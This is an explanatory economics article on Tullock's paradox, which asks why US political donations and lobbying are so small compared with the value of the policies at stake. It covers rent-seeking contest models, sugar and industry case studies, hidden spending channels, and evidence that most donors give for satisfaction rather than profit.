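# Why political spending is so small compared with the value of the policies at stake

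## Tullock's question and the theory behind it

Tullock's puzzle, or the Tullock paradox, is the observation that people and firms spend very little on politics compared with the value of the government decisions their money supposedly buys. The American economist Gordon Tullock (1922–2014) raised it in 1972. He helped found public choice, the branch of economics that treats voters, politicians and officials as people with interests of their own. If political money buys policy, the price looks far too low, but it is hard to see why firms would pay at all otherwise. Most of the evidence comes from the United States, where disclosure of political money is best, and the pattern may differ elsewhere.

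### Rents and rent-seeking

In economics, a rent is income that a policy gives someone beyond what they would earn in open competition. Rent-seeking means spending resources to win or keep such income through politics. A tariff, or tax on imports, can lead to both.

Suppose a country buys 100 million shirts a year at the world price of $10, and its own factories make 40 million of them. The government puts a $2 tariff on every imported shirt. The price in the shops rises to $12, buyers cut back to 90 million shirts, and the home factories, which can now cover higher costs, expand to 50 million. If supply and demand are straight lines, buyers lose $190 million a year. The factories gain $90 million of that, and the treasury collects $80 million on the 40 million shirts still imported. Nobody receives the remaining $20 million. Half of it is the extra cost of making 10 million shirts at home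 instead of importing them, and half is the loss to people who would have bought a shirt at $10 and now go without.

The $90 million is the factories' rent. Economists in the 1950s regarded it as a transfer from buyers to factory owners that left the country as a whole no poorer. On that view the tariff cost society only $20 million, and when economists measured such losses across whole economies, the results were tiny. Tullock (2003), in *The Origin Rent-Seeking Concept*, reprinted a table of these estimates, in which the loss from monopoly in the United States is between 0.01 and 0.07 percent of national product.

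Tullock thought the figures were too low, and explained why in a 1967 article, "The Welfare Costs of Tariffs, Monopolies, and Theft". If a tariff is worth $90 million a year to the shirt factories, their owners have reason to spend up to that amount to get it. The money goes on lawyers, lobbyists and managers' time, all of which could have produced something useful. Importers and shoppers may also spend money to stop the tariff. If the factories alone spend the whole $90 million, the tariff costs society $110 million a year instead of $20 million.

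Theft illustrates the same point. A thief who takes $100 gains exactly what the victim loses, so on the older accounting theft costs society nothing. But thieves spend time and use tools, and householders buy locks. Hillman and Long (2017), in *Rent Seeking*, point out that would-be thieves use up their time and tools before anyone knows which of them will succeed. The cost therefore includes the efforts of those who fail.

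Tullock also gave the example of a firm that could earn a monopoly profit of $100 by driving out its competitors. It would willingly invest $99 to do so, and its accounts would then show a profit of only $1. Economists call the share of a rent spent competing for it "dissipation", which is 99 percent in this example. The early theorists assumed that dissipation was complete. Higgins, Shughart and Tollison summarise their view in *Free entry and efficient rent seeking* as people spending a dollar to capture a dollar.

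Three journals rejected the article before the *Western Economic Journal* accepted it. Tullock remembered the *American Economic Review* rejecting it as wrong, but in the letter that Hillman and Long quote, the editor objected that the idea did not seem "significant enough". In 1974 the *American Economic Review* published a very similar theory by Anne Krueger, an economist who was studying import licences in India and Turkey. She gave rent-seeking its name, apparently without having seen Tullock's article.

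Tullock wanted to keep the term "rent-seeking" narrow. In an essay reprinted in his *The Rent-Seeking Society* (2005), he considered laboratories that race each other to a patent and soap makers whose advertisements cancel out. Both duplicate effort, much as lobbyists do. He declined to call either rent-seeking, because such competition brings benefits as well as costs, whereas lobbying for a privilege makes society poorer.

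### The question of 1972

The 1967 argument implies that people should spend enormous sums on politics, but five years later Tullock observed that they did not. When he published his note, "The Purchase of Politicians", in the same journal, American campaign spending stood at about $200 million. Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder (2003), in *Why is There so Little Money in U.S. Politics?*, calculated that if this sum were an investment earning a reasonable rate of return, it should have brought donors at most $250 million to $300 million over time. The public spending and regulation supposedly at stake came to hundreds of billions. So either donors were earning returns that no ordinary market offers, or most of them were not buying policy.

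A candidate can use the money from a campaign gift, so the gift is not a waste in Tullock's 1967 sense, but the argument about incentives still applies. A firm that would waste up to $90 million to get a tariff would also hand over up to $90 million to get it, and Krueger applied this reasoning to bribes for import licences. The value of the rent sets the upper limit on both the amount society wastes on rent-seeking and the amount rent-seekers pay, although the two amounts can differ.

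Tullock's 1967 article gave the reason to expect heavy spending, assuming complete dissipation, and his 1972 note reported how little there was. In 1980 he published a model of how much rivals for a rent should spend. Popular accounts often date the puzzle later than the 1972 note. Futility Closet's *The Tullock Paradox* (2026), for example, says Tullock first pointed it out in 1980. In *Where are the Rent Seekers?*, Hillman and Ursprung (2016) follow the question through Tullock's writings to a 1989 book in which he took it up again. They cite the economist Roger Congleton, who noted that Tullock was questioning the practical importance of his own discovery.

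### The contest model of 1980

In his 1980 paper "Efficient Rent Seeking", Tullock compared competition for a rent to a lottery. Each rival buys as many tickets as it likes at a dollar each, someone draws one winning ticket, and nobody gets their money back. A rival's chance of winning therefore equals its share of total spending.

Let V be the value of the prize, x the amount that one rival spends, and Y the amount that all the others spend together. The rival's expected profit is

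V · x/(x + Y) − x.

Another dollar of spending costs a dollar and raises the chance of winning by Y/(x + Y)². It pays to go on spending until that extra chance is worth exactly one dollar:

V · Y/(x + Y)² = 1.

If there are n equal rivals, all of them spend the same, so Y = (n − 1)x and x + Y = nx. Substituting these gives V(n − 1)/(n²x) = 1, and therefore

x = (n − 1)V/n² for each rival, and

nx = (n − 1)V/n for all of them together.

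The result is a Nash equilibrium, in which no rival can do better by changing only its own spending. Dissipation is (n − 1)/n, where n is the number of rivals, and depends on nothing else. For a prize of $1 billion, the sums are as follows.

| Equal rivals | Each spends | All spend together | Expected profit of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $250 million | $500 million | $250 million |
| 5 | $160 million | $800 million | $40 million |
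| 10 | $90 million | $900 million | $10 million |
| 100 | $9.9 million | $990 million | $0.1 million |

A firm with no rivals at all could win with a single ticket. Two are enough to use up half the prize.

The lottery fits a prize that only one rival can win, such as an exclusive licence. It fits a tariff less well, because a tariff benefits every shirt factory in the country, including those that spent nothing to get it.

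Hillman and Long set out a more general version, in which a rival's influence is its spending raised to a power β. When β is below 1, each further dollar adds less influence than the one before. Together, n equal rivals spend β(n − 1)V/n, so when β is one half, they spend less than half the value of the prize, however many rivals there are. When β is so large that the highest spender always wins, equal rivals spend the whole value of the prize on average, even if there are only two.

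Values of β between these extremes led Tullock to a paradox. With ten rivals and β equal to 2, the formula gives total spending of $1.8 billion on a prize of $1 billion. Every rival would expect to lose money and would do better to stay out. But if they all stay out, anyone who enters with a few dollars wins the billion. Lockard and Tullock trace the 1980 paper to this discovery in *Efficient Rent-Seeking* (2001), a collection on the long argument that followed. Later theorists showed that the total spending of rational rivals never exceeds the prize on average. The paradox concerns the arithmetic of a lottery and has little to do with the low spending of 1972, but people call both a "paradox", which may be one reason they date the puzzle to 1980.

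### Why low spending is a puzzle

In the lottery with ten rivals, each firm expects a profit of $10 million, so an eleventh has reason to join, and then a twelfth. Suppose joining costs $1 million for a Washington office and knowledgeable staff. With n firms competing for a prize worth V, each expects a profit of V/n² before that cost, so firms keep joining until there are 31. Together they spend about $968 million on the contest and $31 million on joining, which leaves almost none of the $1 billion prize. This is why economists expect free entry to push total spending towards the value of the prize.

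Now suppose that the ten firms spend only $1 million each. Their average return, which is total benefit divided by total spending, is 100 to 1. Whether a firm should spend more depends on its marginal return, the benefit from the next dollar, which here is $90. A firm that doubled its spending to $2 million would raise its chance of winning from 10 percent to about 18 percent, a gain worth about $82 million. All ten firms have this incentive, so spending should rise quickly to the $90 million each that the model predicts.

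Ansolabehere and colleagues apply this reasoning to actual donors. If returns were as high as the raw figures suggest, existing donors should give more, and other firms should move money from ordinary investments into politics. Yet in 2000 only 60 percent of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, even had a committee for making campaign donations. Cato Unbound (2013), an online forum that ran a debate on the paradox, made the same point about lobbying, arguing that rational firms should bid up the price of government favours until the return is no longer exceptional, but that actual firms do not do this.

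The contest model predicts small totals only under rather extreme assumptions. Two equal rivals together spend 1 percent of the prize only if β is 0.02. At that value, a firm that spends twice as much as its rival wins 50.3 percent of the time, so money barely affects the result. With β at 1, total spending is also about 1 percent of the prize's value to the stronger rival if the prize is worth a hundred times as much to that rival as to the weaker one, because the weaker one has little reason to spend.

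Hillman and Long offer uncertainty as another possible reason for the low sums. When firms do not know how many rivals they face and each extra dollar buys less influence than the last, they spend less in total than they would if they knew the number. Laboratory evidence is less help in explaining low spending. Hillman and Ursprung note that people in experimental contests of this kind tend to spend too much, sometimes more than the prize is worth.

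### How money reaches American politics

Individuals in the United States may give money directly to candidates and parties, up to legal limits. Companies and unions may not give their own funds to federal candidates, but they can set up political action committees (PACs), which collect voluntary donations, mostly from managers or members, and give limited sums to candidates. Since the Supreme Court decided *Buckley v. Valeo* in 1976, individuals and groups have also been free to spend as much as they like for or against a candidate if they do not coordinate with a campaign. Super PACs, which date from 2010, raise and spend unlimited sums on elections independently of campaigns but may not give to candidates. Lobbying, meaning paid communication with officials to influence policy, has no spending limit and is reported separately from election spending.

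### The explanations on offer

In the half century since Tullock's note, economists and political scientists have proposed several explanations for the low spending.

- The gap may be smaller than it looks, because the usual figures leave out some political spending or overstate what the spending could have bought.
- Most donors may give for the satisfaction of taking part, with no expectation of private gain, which economists call consumption giving.
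- Political money may buy very little, in which case donors are right not to give more.
- Politicians may sell favours cheaply because they bargain from a weak position, for instance when a colleague would do the same favour for less.
- Those who would gain from a policy may fail to combine, since each prefers to leave the others to pay (free-riding), or they may never get past the cost of starting.
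- Legal limits, the risk that a politician will break a promise no court would enforce, and the anger of voters may all hold spending down.

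## How large the gap is, and whether it is miscounted

How low political spending is, and therefore whether it needs an explanation, depends on what one counts as spending and what one compares it with.

### The latest totals

Spending on federal lobbying passed $5 billion for the first time in 2025. Bloomberg Government, a political news and data service, put the total at about $5.3 billion, and another count came to $5.08 billion. Both are based on the reports lobbyists file under the Lobbying Disclosure Act. When a company hires a lobbying firm, the company reports the fee as an expense and the firm reports it as income, so anyone totaling the reports has to leave out one of the two. The difference of about $200 million probably comes from different ways of removing these duplicates and handling late or corrected reports.

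The nonprofit OpenSecrets projected that spending on the 2026 federal midterm elections would reach $11.9 billion, according to International Business Times' *The Midterms Are Set To Cost Nearly $12 Billion* (2026). The figure was still a projection after the vote because campaigns had not yet filed their final reports. Spending on the 2022 federal midterms was $8.9 billion, or about $10.2 billion after adjusting for inflation, so the projected real increase is about 17 percent. Outside groups, which campaign independently of the candidates, account for $3.9 billion of the projected total, 85 percent more than four years earlier. Candidates had raised about $3.56 billion by early November, according to USAFacts' *How much money are candidates raising for the 2026 midterm?* (2026).

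Another post-election figure of $12 billion measures something different. Greenwood (2026), in *How the 2026 Midterms Became a $12 Billion Cycle*, reports that AdImpact, a company that tracks political advertising, counted more than $12 billion in ad spending. That count covers only advertising, but at every level of government. House and Senate races accounted for about $5.8 billion, races for governor $2.6 billion and lower offices about $3 billion. The OpenSecrets projection covers all kinds of campaign spending, but it excludes state races and ballot measures, as Hamrick (2026) notes in *What Nearly $12 Billion Couldn't Buy*. The two measures are easy to confuse because they also matched in 2022, when AdImpact (2026) counted $8.9 billion of advertising.

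The table compares federal election spending with the federal budget and gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything the country produces in a year. The election and budget figures for 2000 come from Ansolabehere and colleagues.

| Year | Election spending | Federal government spending | Elections as share of government spending | Elections as share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1972 | $0.2 billion | $0.23 trillion | 0.09% | 0.02% |
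| 2000 | $3 billion | $2 trillion | 0.15% | 0.03% |
| 2026 | $11.9 billion | about $7 trillion | 0.17% | 0.04% |

The shares are approximate because only the 1972 and 2000 elections included a presidential race, and the three totals do not cover exactly the same kinds of spending. Still, election spending has roughly doubled as a share of the budget since Tullock wrote, and it remains below 0.2 percent.

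Election spending is counted over a two-year cycle, so it should be compared with two years of government spending. If lobbying spending in 2026 matches 2025, elections and lobbying together will cost about $22 billion over the two years. The government will spend roughly $14 trillion in that time, so political spending comes to about 16 cents for every $100 of public money.

The blogger Scott Alexander (2019), in *Too Much Dark Money In Almonds*, tried a wider count of political spending for 2018. He added up $5 billion for elections, $3.5 billion for lobbying, about $500 million for think tanks, and the budgets of large advocacy groups such as the National Rifle Association. The total was about $10 billion, $2 billion less than his figure for the American almond industry's yearly earnings. Elections and one year of lobbying now come to about $17 billion, twice what they were in 2018 and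 more than his almond figure. The comparison gives a sense of scale, but it doesn't show how political spending compares with the value of government decisions.

### Sugar and other industries

Comparisons for single industries come closer to Tullock's question, and the best known concerns sugar. American policy keeps sugar above the world price, so consumers pay growers and processors more. In 1985 the subsidy survived a House vote on a sugar amendment to that year's farm bill, 267 to 146.

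The economist Thomas Stratmann later estimated how much of that majority the industry's money had produced by relating members' votes to the contributions they had received from sugar PACs. These PACs also give to members who already support the subsidy, so a simple comparison would overstate the effect of money. To correct for this, he estimated the effects of money on votes and of votes on money together. Ansolabehere and colleagues report that he found a $3,000 contribution made a yes vote almost certain. He calculated that without the contributions, the House would have voted 203 to 210, effectively ending the subsidy.

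The General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, valued the transfer from consumers to the sugar industry at $1.1 billion a year from 1989 to 1991. Ansolabehere and colleagues conclude that $192,000 of contributions in 1985 bought the industry more than $5 billion over five years, or about $26,000 for every dollar contributed.

The $192,000 seems to cover only part of what the industry spent. Stratmann estimates that the money changed 64 votes, the difference between 267 and 203, and 64 votes at $3,000 each come to exactly $192,000. The figure therefore appears to count only the money that changed votes, which would leave out gifts to members who supported sugar anyway. It also excludes lobbying.

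Most of the 64 votes also turned out to be unnecessary. Switching four votes would have turned a 203–210 loss into a 207–206 win, so $12,000 given to the right four members would have saved the subsidy. The average return on the contributions was very high, but the marginal return on the last $180,000 was zero. The industry could not have known beforehand exactly how close the vote would be.

The sugar vote is also a poor sample, because people cite it for the industry's success and rarely cite campaigns that spent money and lost. In Tullock's lottery with a hundred equal rivals, the winner collects about a hundred times what it spent. The prize looks very cheap if you count only the winner's spending, but all hundred together spent 99 percent of its value. A fair average for sugar would include the spending of industries that lost similar votes, and of any food manufacturers that lobbied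 for cheaper sugar.

Failed campaigns cannot account for the whole ratio, however. To explain a return of $26,000 per dollar spent, about 26,000 campaigns of the same size would have to fail for each one that succeeded, but only about 3,000 PACs were active in the federal elections of 2000.

Ansolabehere and colleagues give similar figures for other industries. The contributions below are for the 2000 elections and include donations by individual employees.

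| Industry | Contributions | Policy for comparison | Dollars of policy per dollar given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence | $13.2 million | $134 billion in procurement contracts in fiscal year 2000 | about 10,000 |
| Crops | $3.3 million | $22.1 billion in loans and price supports in 2000 | about 6,700 |
| Dairy | $1.3 million | almost $1 billion in price supports under a 2002 law | about 770 |
| Oil and gas | $33.6 million | $1.7 billion in subsidies to the energy industry in 1999 | about 50 |

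The ratio for defence is 200 times the ratio for oil and gas. If contributions bought policy at a market price, these ratios should be fairly similar, so the difference suggests that the policy figures do not measure what the money bought.

### What the money could have changed

The defence figure is the clearest example. The government would have bought aircraft, ships and ammunition in 2000 even if no contractor had given a dollar to a politician. Also, most of the $134 billion went on wages, materials and other production costs, which are not part of a contractor's rent.

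If contributions could redirect 1 percent of the contracts, and the winning firms earned a rent of 10 percent on them, the amount at stake would be $134 million, and the ratio would fall from about 10,000 to about 10. These percentages are only illustrative, but they show how much the ratio depends on how the amount at stake is measured. The $13.2 million also leaves out whatever the firms spent on lobbying, and including it would lower the ratio further.

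Most federal money goes to pensions, health care, defence and interest on the national debt, and most of it would go there no matter who lobbied. A group's political spending should therefore be compared with the value of the policy it wants multiplied by how much the spending raises the policy's chances. If Congress is 95 percent likely to renew a $1 billion subsidy and a lobbying campaign would raise that to 96 percent, the campaign is worth $10 million to the recipients, even though the budget shows $1 billion.

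A policy can also cost the public much more than its recipients gain. Hillman and Ursprung take an example from Tullock's 1989 book, in which a city helps its bus drivers by subsidising routes that hardly anyone uses. The drivers gain from the extra demand for their work, but much of the subsidy pays for running nearly empty buses. If the city spends $10 million and the drivers are $3 million better off, they have no reason to spend more than $3 million to get the policy. Comparing their political spending with the $10 million would make it look too small, because that figure is more than three times what they gain.

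On the other hand, the budget leaves out many of the gains and costs at stake in policy. Producers' gains from a tariff, for instance, don't appear as public spending. Consumers pay for much of the sugar programme through higher prices. Regulation costs the government little, but Ansolabehere and colleagues put the actual and potential costs of complying with it at hundreds of billions of dollars in 2000.

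A rough test is to assume that groups spend as much on politics as the rents they are contesting are worth. The $22 billion of election and lobbying money would then correspond to $22 billion of rents over two years. Ten programmes the size of the sugar programme around 1990, which was worth an estimated $1.1 billion a year, would account for all of it. So would the crop supports of 2000, if farmers kept half the money as rent and the programme continued at that level for two years. Either would leave no rents for banks, drug companies, defence contractors or anyone else.

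The better measure therefore greatly reduces the gap, perhaps by a factor of a thousand in the defence case, but eliminates it only if money can change very few decisions. The gap in the sugar case is harder to dismiss this way, because the $1.1 billion a year estimates the transfer itself and, by Stratmann's figures, the vote would have gone the other way without the money.

### Spending that the totals miss

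The spending figures may also be too low. Hillman and Ursprung point out that governments that benefit from handing out rents have little reason to collect data on the competition for them. Researchers have looked for indirect signs, such as the number of lawyers in a population or the number of expensive restaurants and golf courses in a capital city. These signs can suggest where rent-seeking is common, but they do not give a total in dollars.

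*The Political Power of Firms* (Bombardini and Trebbi, 2025) reviews research on several channels that the usual figures leave out, including charity. American companies often give through foundations, which have to disclose their grant recipients. With Marianne Bertrand and Raymond Fisman, Bombardini and Trebbi matched these grants to congressional districts. They found that a foundation gave more to charities in a district when the local representative joined a committee that dealt with the company's lobbying interests. They estimated that 6.3 percent of corporate charitable giving is political. At that rate, about $2.3 billion of the $36.55 billion that American companies gave to charity in 2023 would be political, more than half of what organisations spent on federal lobbying that year.

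Charitable grants can also produce support for a company's position on regulation. Anyone may comment when a federal agency proposes a rule. A later study by the same group with Brad Hackinen found that a grant from a company's foundation made the recipient 76 percent more likely to comment on a rule the company had also commented on. Comments from a company and its grant recipient also used more similar language than other pairs of comments did. In one case, a homeless shelter in Louisiana that had received money from the AT&T Foundation commented on AT&T's proposed merger with T-Mobile.

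Some lobbying also goes unreported. People who spend less than 20 percent of their time on lobbying do not have to register, even if one of their calls decides whether a bill passes. Tom Daschle, a former Democratic senator, joined a lobbying firm as a "special policy adviser" in 2005 and registered as a lobbyist only in 2016. Others advise on strategy without contacting officials themselves, which also keeps them off the register. The official figure of about $5 billion is therefore too low by an unknown amount, because nobody knows how much these people earn in total.

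"Dark money" is political spending by groups that do not have to name their donors. Many are "social welfare" organisations, which may spend up to half their money on politics. Bombardini and Trebbi explain how a chain of them can get round this limit. An organisation that receives a dollar spends 50 cents on politics and grants the other 50 cents to a second organisation, which spends 25 cents on politics and passes on 25 cents, and so on. The total political spending is 50 + 25 + 12.5 + … cents, which approaches the whole dollar as the chain gets longer.

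Hamrick reports that dark money groups provided at least $1.47 billion of federal spending in the 2026 midterms. The OpenSecrets total already includes this money, so adding it again would count it twice. Secrecy about donors mainly makes it hard to tell which company or person paid. Dark money causes the total to be too low only where a group's spending is also left out of the count, as with some advertisements that discuss an issue without openly supporting a candidate.

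Hidden influence can also be very cheap. When the energy company Entergy wanted to build a power plant in New Orleans, it paid $55,000 through consultants for a campaign in which actors posed as supporters at two city council meetings. The council approved the plant, then fined the company $5 million after the scheme came to light. Counting every such campaign would add little to total spending, and the successful ones would make influence look even cheaper.

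### A fuller measure for large firms

Bombardini and Trebbi also tried to combine several channels into one figure. They took 716 companies that were active in 2015 and had been in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, at some time between 2000 and 2024. For each company, they added up five components, using averages for 2015 and 2016. The table lists the components from largest to smallest.

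| Component | How they priced it |
|---|---|
| Employees' votes | $145.6 for each employee in the United States |
| Lobbying | The amount in federal lobbying reports |
| Political charity | 14.3 percent of what the company's foundation gave |
| Political connections | The estimated gain in government contracts when a federal official joins the company as an executive |
| Campaign contributions | Donations by the company's PAC, its employees and the company itself |

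They took the price of a vote from their earlier research on what an employee's vote is worth to a politician. They estimated each company's number of American employees from the share of its revenue earned in the United States. The 14.3 percent for charity adds the 6.3 percent that follows committee seats to the 8 percent that foundations give to non-profits commenting on the same rules.

The five components averaged about 0.05 percent of a company's revenue. The mean total was $7 million a year and the median was $2.6 million, which indicates that a few companies spent far more than the rest. Bombardini and Trebbi compare these sums with the median pay of S&P 500 chief executives, which was $9.9 million. They argue that spending on political influence at a similar scale deserves attention, since few people would call executive pay a trivial expense.

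The comparison is less favourable with medians, because the median company's political total was only about a quarter of median chief executive pay. Executive pay is also a weak test of Tullock's puzzle, because it doesn't measure what a change in policy would be worth to the company. Bombardini and Trebbi themselves note that large companies typically spend 5 to 10 percent of revenue on research or on marketing, which is at least a hundred times what they spend on politics on this measure.

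Part of the total is the value assigned to employees' votes, which is not spending. For a company with 100,000 American employees, the measure includes $14.6 million for their votes, but the company hired them for their work and paid nothing extra for their political influence. These votes do give companies influence, and they help explain why some large employers give politicians so little money. But Tullock asked why people pay so little, and the votes add nothing to what companies pay. Since votes are the largest of the five components, the companies' actual spending was well below 0.05 percent of revenue.

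The price of political connections raises a similar problem. Bombardini and Trebbi value a former official by the contracts that the appointment brings in, which may be worth far more than the official's salary. Those contracts are a benefit to the company, so comparing this measure of spending with its benefits would count part of the benefit as spending. The measure may also overstate spending because it includes all donations by employees, although only 16.7 percent of these go to candidates whom the company's PAC also supports.

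Other omissions make the total too low. Bombardini and Trebbi had no usable data on dark money, public advertising campaigns or fake grassroots groups, and they used the official lobbying figures without adjustment. They also could not observe unspent threats, which is money that a group is known to be ready to spend against a politician but does not need to. Such threats may be a large source of influence, but they do not add to what companies actually pay.

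Even a large undercount would leave the total small. If the true figure were ten times as high, companies would still spend only 0.5 percent of revenue on politics, a tenth or less of what they typically spend on research or marketing. On the published figure, a company with $20 billion in revenue spends $10 million a year on politics. A tax cut worth 1 percent of its revenue would save it $200 million a year. Doubling its political spending would pay for itself within a year if it raised the chance of that tax cut by just over 5 percentage points.

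## The view that donors give for satisfaction and not for profit

Ansolabehere and colleagues dispute the assumption behind Tullock's puzzle, that political donors want something for their money. They argue that for most donors a campaign gift is a form of consumption, like a gift to public radio, so there is no reason to expect the total to come anywhere near the value of government policy.

Individuals gave about $2.4 billion of the $3 billion that American campaigns raised for the 2000 elections. Companies, unions and associations gave about $380 million from their own funds, mostly to party accounts exempt from contribution limits, and public funding supplied another $235 million. A national survey suggested that 10 percent of adults, or 21 million people, had given something, which makes the average about $115 per donor.

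A donation of $115 is too small to buy a law. Ansolabehere and colleagues think people give because they care about a cause, find an election exciting or are asked by a friend. Donors are also more likely than other people to vote, attend meetings and write to politicians, none of which brings them a private profit.

However, the average does not show that small gifts supplied most of the money. If 200,000 of the donors had given $9,000 each and the rest about $29 each, the average would be the same, but 1 percent of donors would have supplied three quarters of the total.

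### Income against government spending

If giving is consumption, it should rise with people's incomes, as spending on holidays does. If it is an investment, it should rise with government spending, because there is more to win. Researchers cannot use national figures to tell which explanation is right, because income and federal spending per person have grown almost in step. Ansolabehere and colleagues therefore compared each state with itself over time, using 326 observations of spending on governors' races between 1976 and 2000.

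The elasticity of campaign spending, meaning the percentage change that goes with a 1 percent change in something else, was 1.17 for personal income and −0.09 for state government spending. If a state's income per person rose by 10 percent, its campaign spending per person would be expected to rise by about 12 percent, while a bigger state budget made no detectable difference. Close races also attracted much more money.

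The budget estimate is imprecise. Its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −0.7 to 0.5, so a 10 percent larger budget could still be associated with 5 percent more campaign spending. A state's budget is also a poor measure of what donors could gain from it. Some rents also grow with income. A casino licence, for example, is worth more in a rich state than in a poor one, so an effect of income on campaign spending does not rule out that donors give for profit.

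In House races during the 1990s, the link with income was weaker, with an elasticity of 0.43, perhaps because candidates also raise money outside their districts. The two candidates together spent an average of $709,000 in low-income districts and just over $1 million in high-income ones. The closeness of the race mattered more. Average spending was $396,000 where the margin was over 30 points and $1.35 million where it was under 5 points.

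Presidential campaign spending showed no upward trend as a share of GDP between 1912 and 2000, although federal spending grew from about 2 percent of GDP to nearly a fifth. This is evidence against the idea that donors invest in proportion to the size of government. But the law helped keep the later figures down, because from 1976 presidential candidates who took public funds had to accept a spending limit that rose only with consumer prices.

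The period before 1912 fits the consumption view less well. Presidential campaigns in the 1880s and 1890s spent about three times as much, relative to national income, as typical campaigns since. Spending collapsed in the first decade of the twentieth century, after reformers had introduced the secret ballot and reduced the power of party machines over government jobs and contracts. The secret ballot made it nearly impossible to buy votes. These reforms changed what political money could buy, but there is no obvious reason they would have made giving less enjoyable.

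Ansolabehere and colleagues also looked at 94 top executives who had a lot to gain from policy, at 12 large companies including Boeing, Pfizer and Exxon Mobil. The executives gave an average of $7,500 each over 1997 and 1998, when the law allowed them $50,000. This was about 0.05 percent of their pay, close to the 0.04 percent of national income that went to campaigns in 2000, as one would expect if they gave for the same reasons as other donors. But $3,000 of the $7,500 went to their own company's PAC, which suggests that their employer's interests played some part.

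### Why small donors would weaken interest groups

The consumption view also suggests why interest groups spend so little. Suppose a group offers a member of Congress $5,000 and expects a favour in return. If the member can raise the same sum from fifty supporters at $100 each, refusing means only the extra work of asking them. The group therefore has little leverage, however much the favour is worth to it, and it gives little because it would get little for its money.

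This argument depends on who gives more when candidates need more money. In House races with margins of at least 30 points, individuals supplied 48 percent of the candidates' funds and PACs 46 percent. In races with margins under 5 points, the shares were 60 and 31 percent, and gifts of less than $500 accounted for most of the difference. Given the average cost of these races, the percentages imply that a close race attracted about $950,000 more than a safe one, with about $620,000 of the increase coming from individuals and $235,000 from PACs. PACs gave more than twice as much in the close races, so candidates did not rely on individuals alone.

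The pattern was clearer in the Senate. In the 1990s, a typical race cost $24 million in California and $2 million in a small state. PACs gave about $2 million in California and $950,000 in Wyoming and North Dakota, so they supplied only about $1 million of the extra $22 million. Ansolabehere and colleagues conclude that some 20 million small donors protect themselves and everyone else from special interests.

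### What executives and employees want

Small donors protect politicians from interest groups only if they are not giving on behalf of those groups. Teso (2022), in *What Drives U.S. Corporate Elites' Campaign Contribution Behavior?*, followed the personal donations of 401,557 directors and senior executives at 14,807 American companies from 1999 to 2018. These directors and executives supplied 19 percent of all donations in federal elections.

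A bank director may give to a member of Congress because they share the same politics or because the director wants influence. To separate these motives, Teso compared each executive's giving to the same member when the member sat on a committee that handled the main lobbying issues of the executive's industry and when the member did not. He also controlled for changes in each member's general popularity with donors and each executive's general willingness to give. An executive was 11 percent more likely to give when the member sat on a relevant committee.

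The executives appear to have been responding to committee members' power, and not just to the interest in banking that a seat on the banking committee might indicate. A seat would indicate that interest in members of either party, but Teso found that donations increased by 20 percent for members of the majority party, who control the committee's agenda, and found no effect for the minority. The increase was larger still for committee chairs. Donations also changed when a member joined or left a committee, and not before.

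But Teso estimates that the wish for influence accounted for only $20 million over the whole period, or 5.8 percent of the executives' gifts to members on relevant committees. The same people gave $6.24 billion in federal elections. The $20 million is a lower bound because it leaves out gifts that might influence votes outside the committees, and the test did not cover presidential candidates or super PACs.

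Teso compares the executives' $20 million in strategic giving with $37.6 million from the same companies' PACs. The PAC figure looks much too low, because Bonica (2016), in *Avenues of influence*, counted $302 million from corporate PACs in the 2012 election cycle alone. The executives' strategic giving was therefore probably much smaller relative to PAC money than Teso's comparison suggests.

Other studies connect personal gifts with business. Gordon, Hafer and Landa (2007, cited by Teso and Bonica) found that chief executives were more likely to donate when their pay depended more on the company's performance. The way their pay is calculated should make no difference to people who give only for pleasure. Richter and Werner (2017, cited by Teso) found that when candidates announced that they would stop taking PAC money, chief executives whose company's PAC had supported those candidates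 became more likely to give to them personally. This suggests that personal gifts can replace PAC gifts.

Stuckatz (2021), in *How the Workplace Affects Employee Political Contributions*, linked donations by employees and PACs at 12,737 public companies. Both executives and ordinary employees gave more to a politician when their company's PAC supported that politician. But 16.7 percent of employees' donations matched their PACs' choices, so even if companies had prompted all of those, five sixths of the money would still have gone elsewhere.

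Bonica's own results support the consumption view more strongly. Among the directors and chief executives of Fortune 500 companies he studied, only 3 percent of those who gave to a presidential nominee in 2012 gave to both Barack Obama and Mitt Romney. An investor who wanted access to the winner might have given to both. Corporate PACs moved money towards the Democrats after the party won Congress in 2006, while the directors and executives tended to give more when their preferred party was out of power.

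Bonica then tested two ways of predicting each donor's gifts. One used only the ideological distance between donor and candidate. The other used qualities that an investor would value in a candidate, such as holding office, belonging to the majority party and being likely to win. The table shows how many donors each method predicted better, among those who made at least 25 federal contributions between 2004 and 2012.

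| Donors | Ideology predicts better | Investment predicts better | No clear difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals, random sample | 4,223 | 90 | 687 |
| Fortune 500 directors and chief executives | 397 | 27 | 366 |
| Corporate PACs | 111 | 680 | 402 |

Teso's and Bonica's findings are compatible, because an executive can give mostly to politicians he agrees with and still favour those who could help his company. *Mixing Motives*, a study of executives' donations from 1980 to 2024, found evidence of both motives. Executives gave a larger share of their money strategically than other donors did, but a substantial part still reflected their own views.

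Ideological giving is not always consumption in the strict sense. Someone who gives $100 to a candidate who opposes abortion cannot expect to change the law, so the main return is probably the satisfaction of taking part. But someone who gives $100 million may well expect to change it, without hoping for any private gain. This donor isn't rent-seeking but is still trying to buy policy, so one can still ask why people who care so much about policy don't spend more.

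### Who supplies the money now

Individuals still provide most campaign money. They supplied 78 percent of what congressional candidates raised for the 2018 elections, according to Teso. Public Citizen's *Corporations Pour Record-Smashing $737 Million Into 2026 Midterms* (2026) reports record corporate spending, but that total is only about 6 percent of the elections' projected $11.9 billion cost.

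The number of small donors has also grown, at least on the Democratic side. Political Wire's *Republicans Face a Small Donor Problem* (2026) reports that the number of people giving through ActBlue, the main Democratic fundraising platform, rose from 4.9 million to about 6.6 million between the 2022 and 2026 midterms. The number giving through WinRed, its Republican counterpart, fell by about 30 percent. Federal campaigns took in over $4 billion from small donors in 2020, up from $1 billion four years earlier, according to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute.

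Giving by very large donors has grown faster. The Brennan Center found that in 2022 the 100 largest donors gave 60 percent more than all small donors combined. A small donor is usually defined as someone who gives $200 or less. In 2024, a presidential year, each group gave 16 percent of all donations, according to OpenSecrets figures published by the news site WhoWhatWhy.

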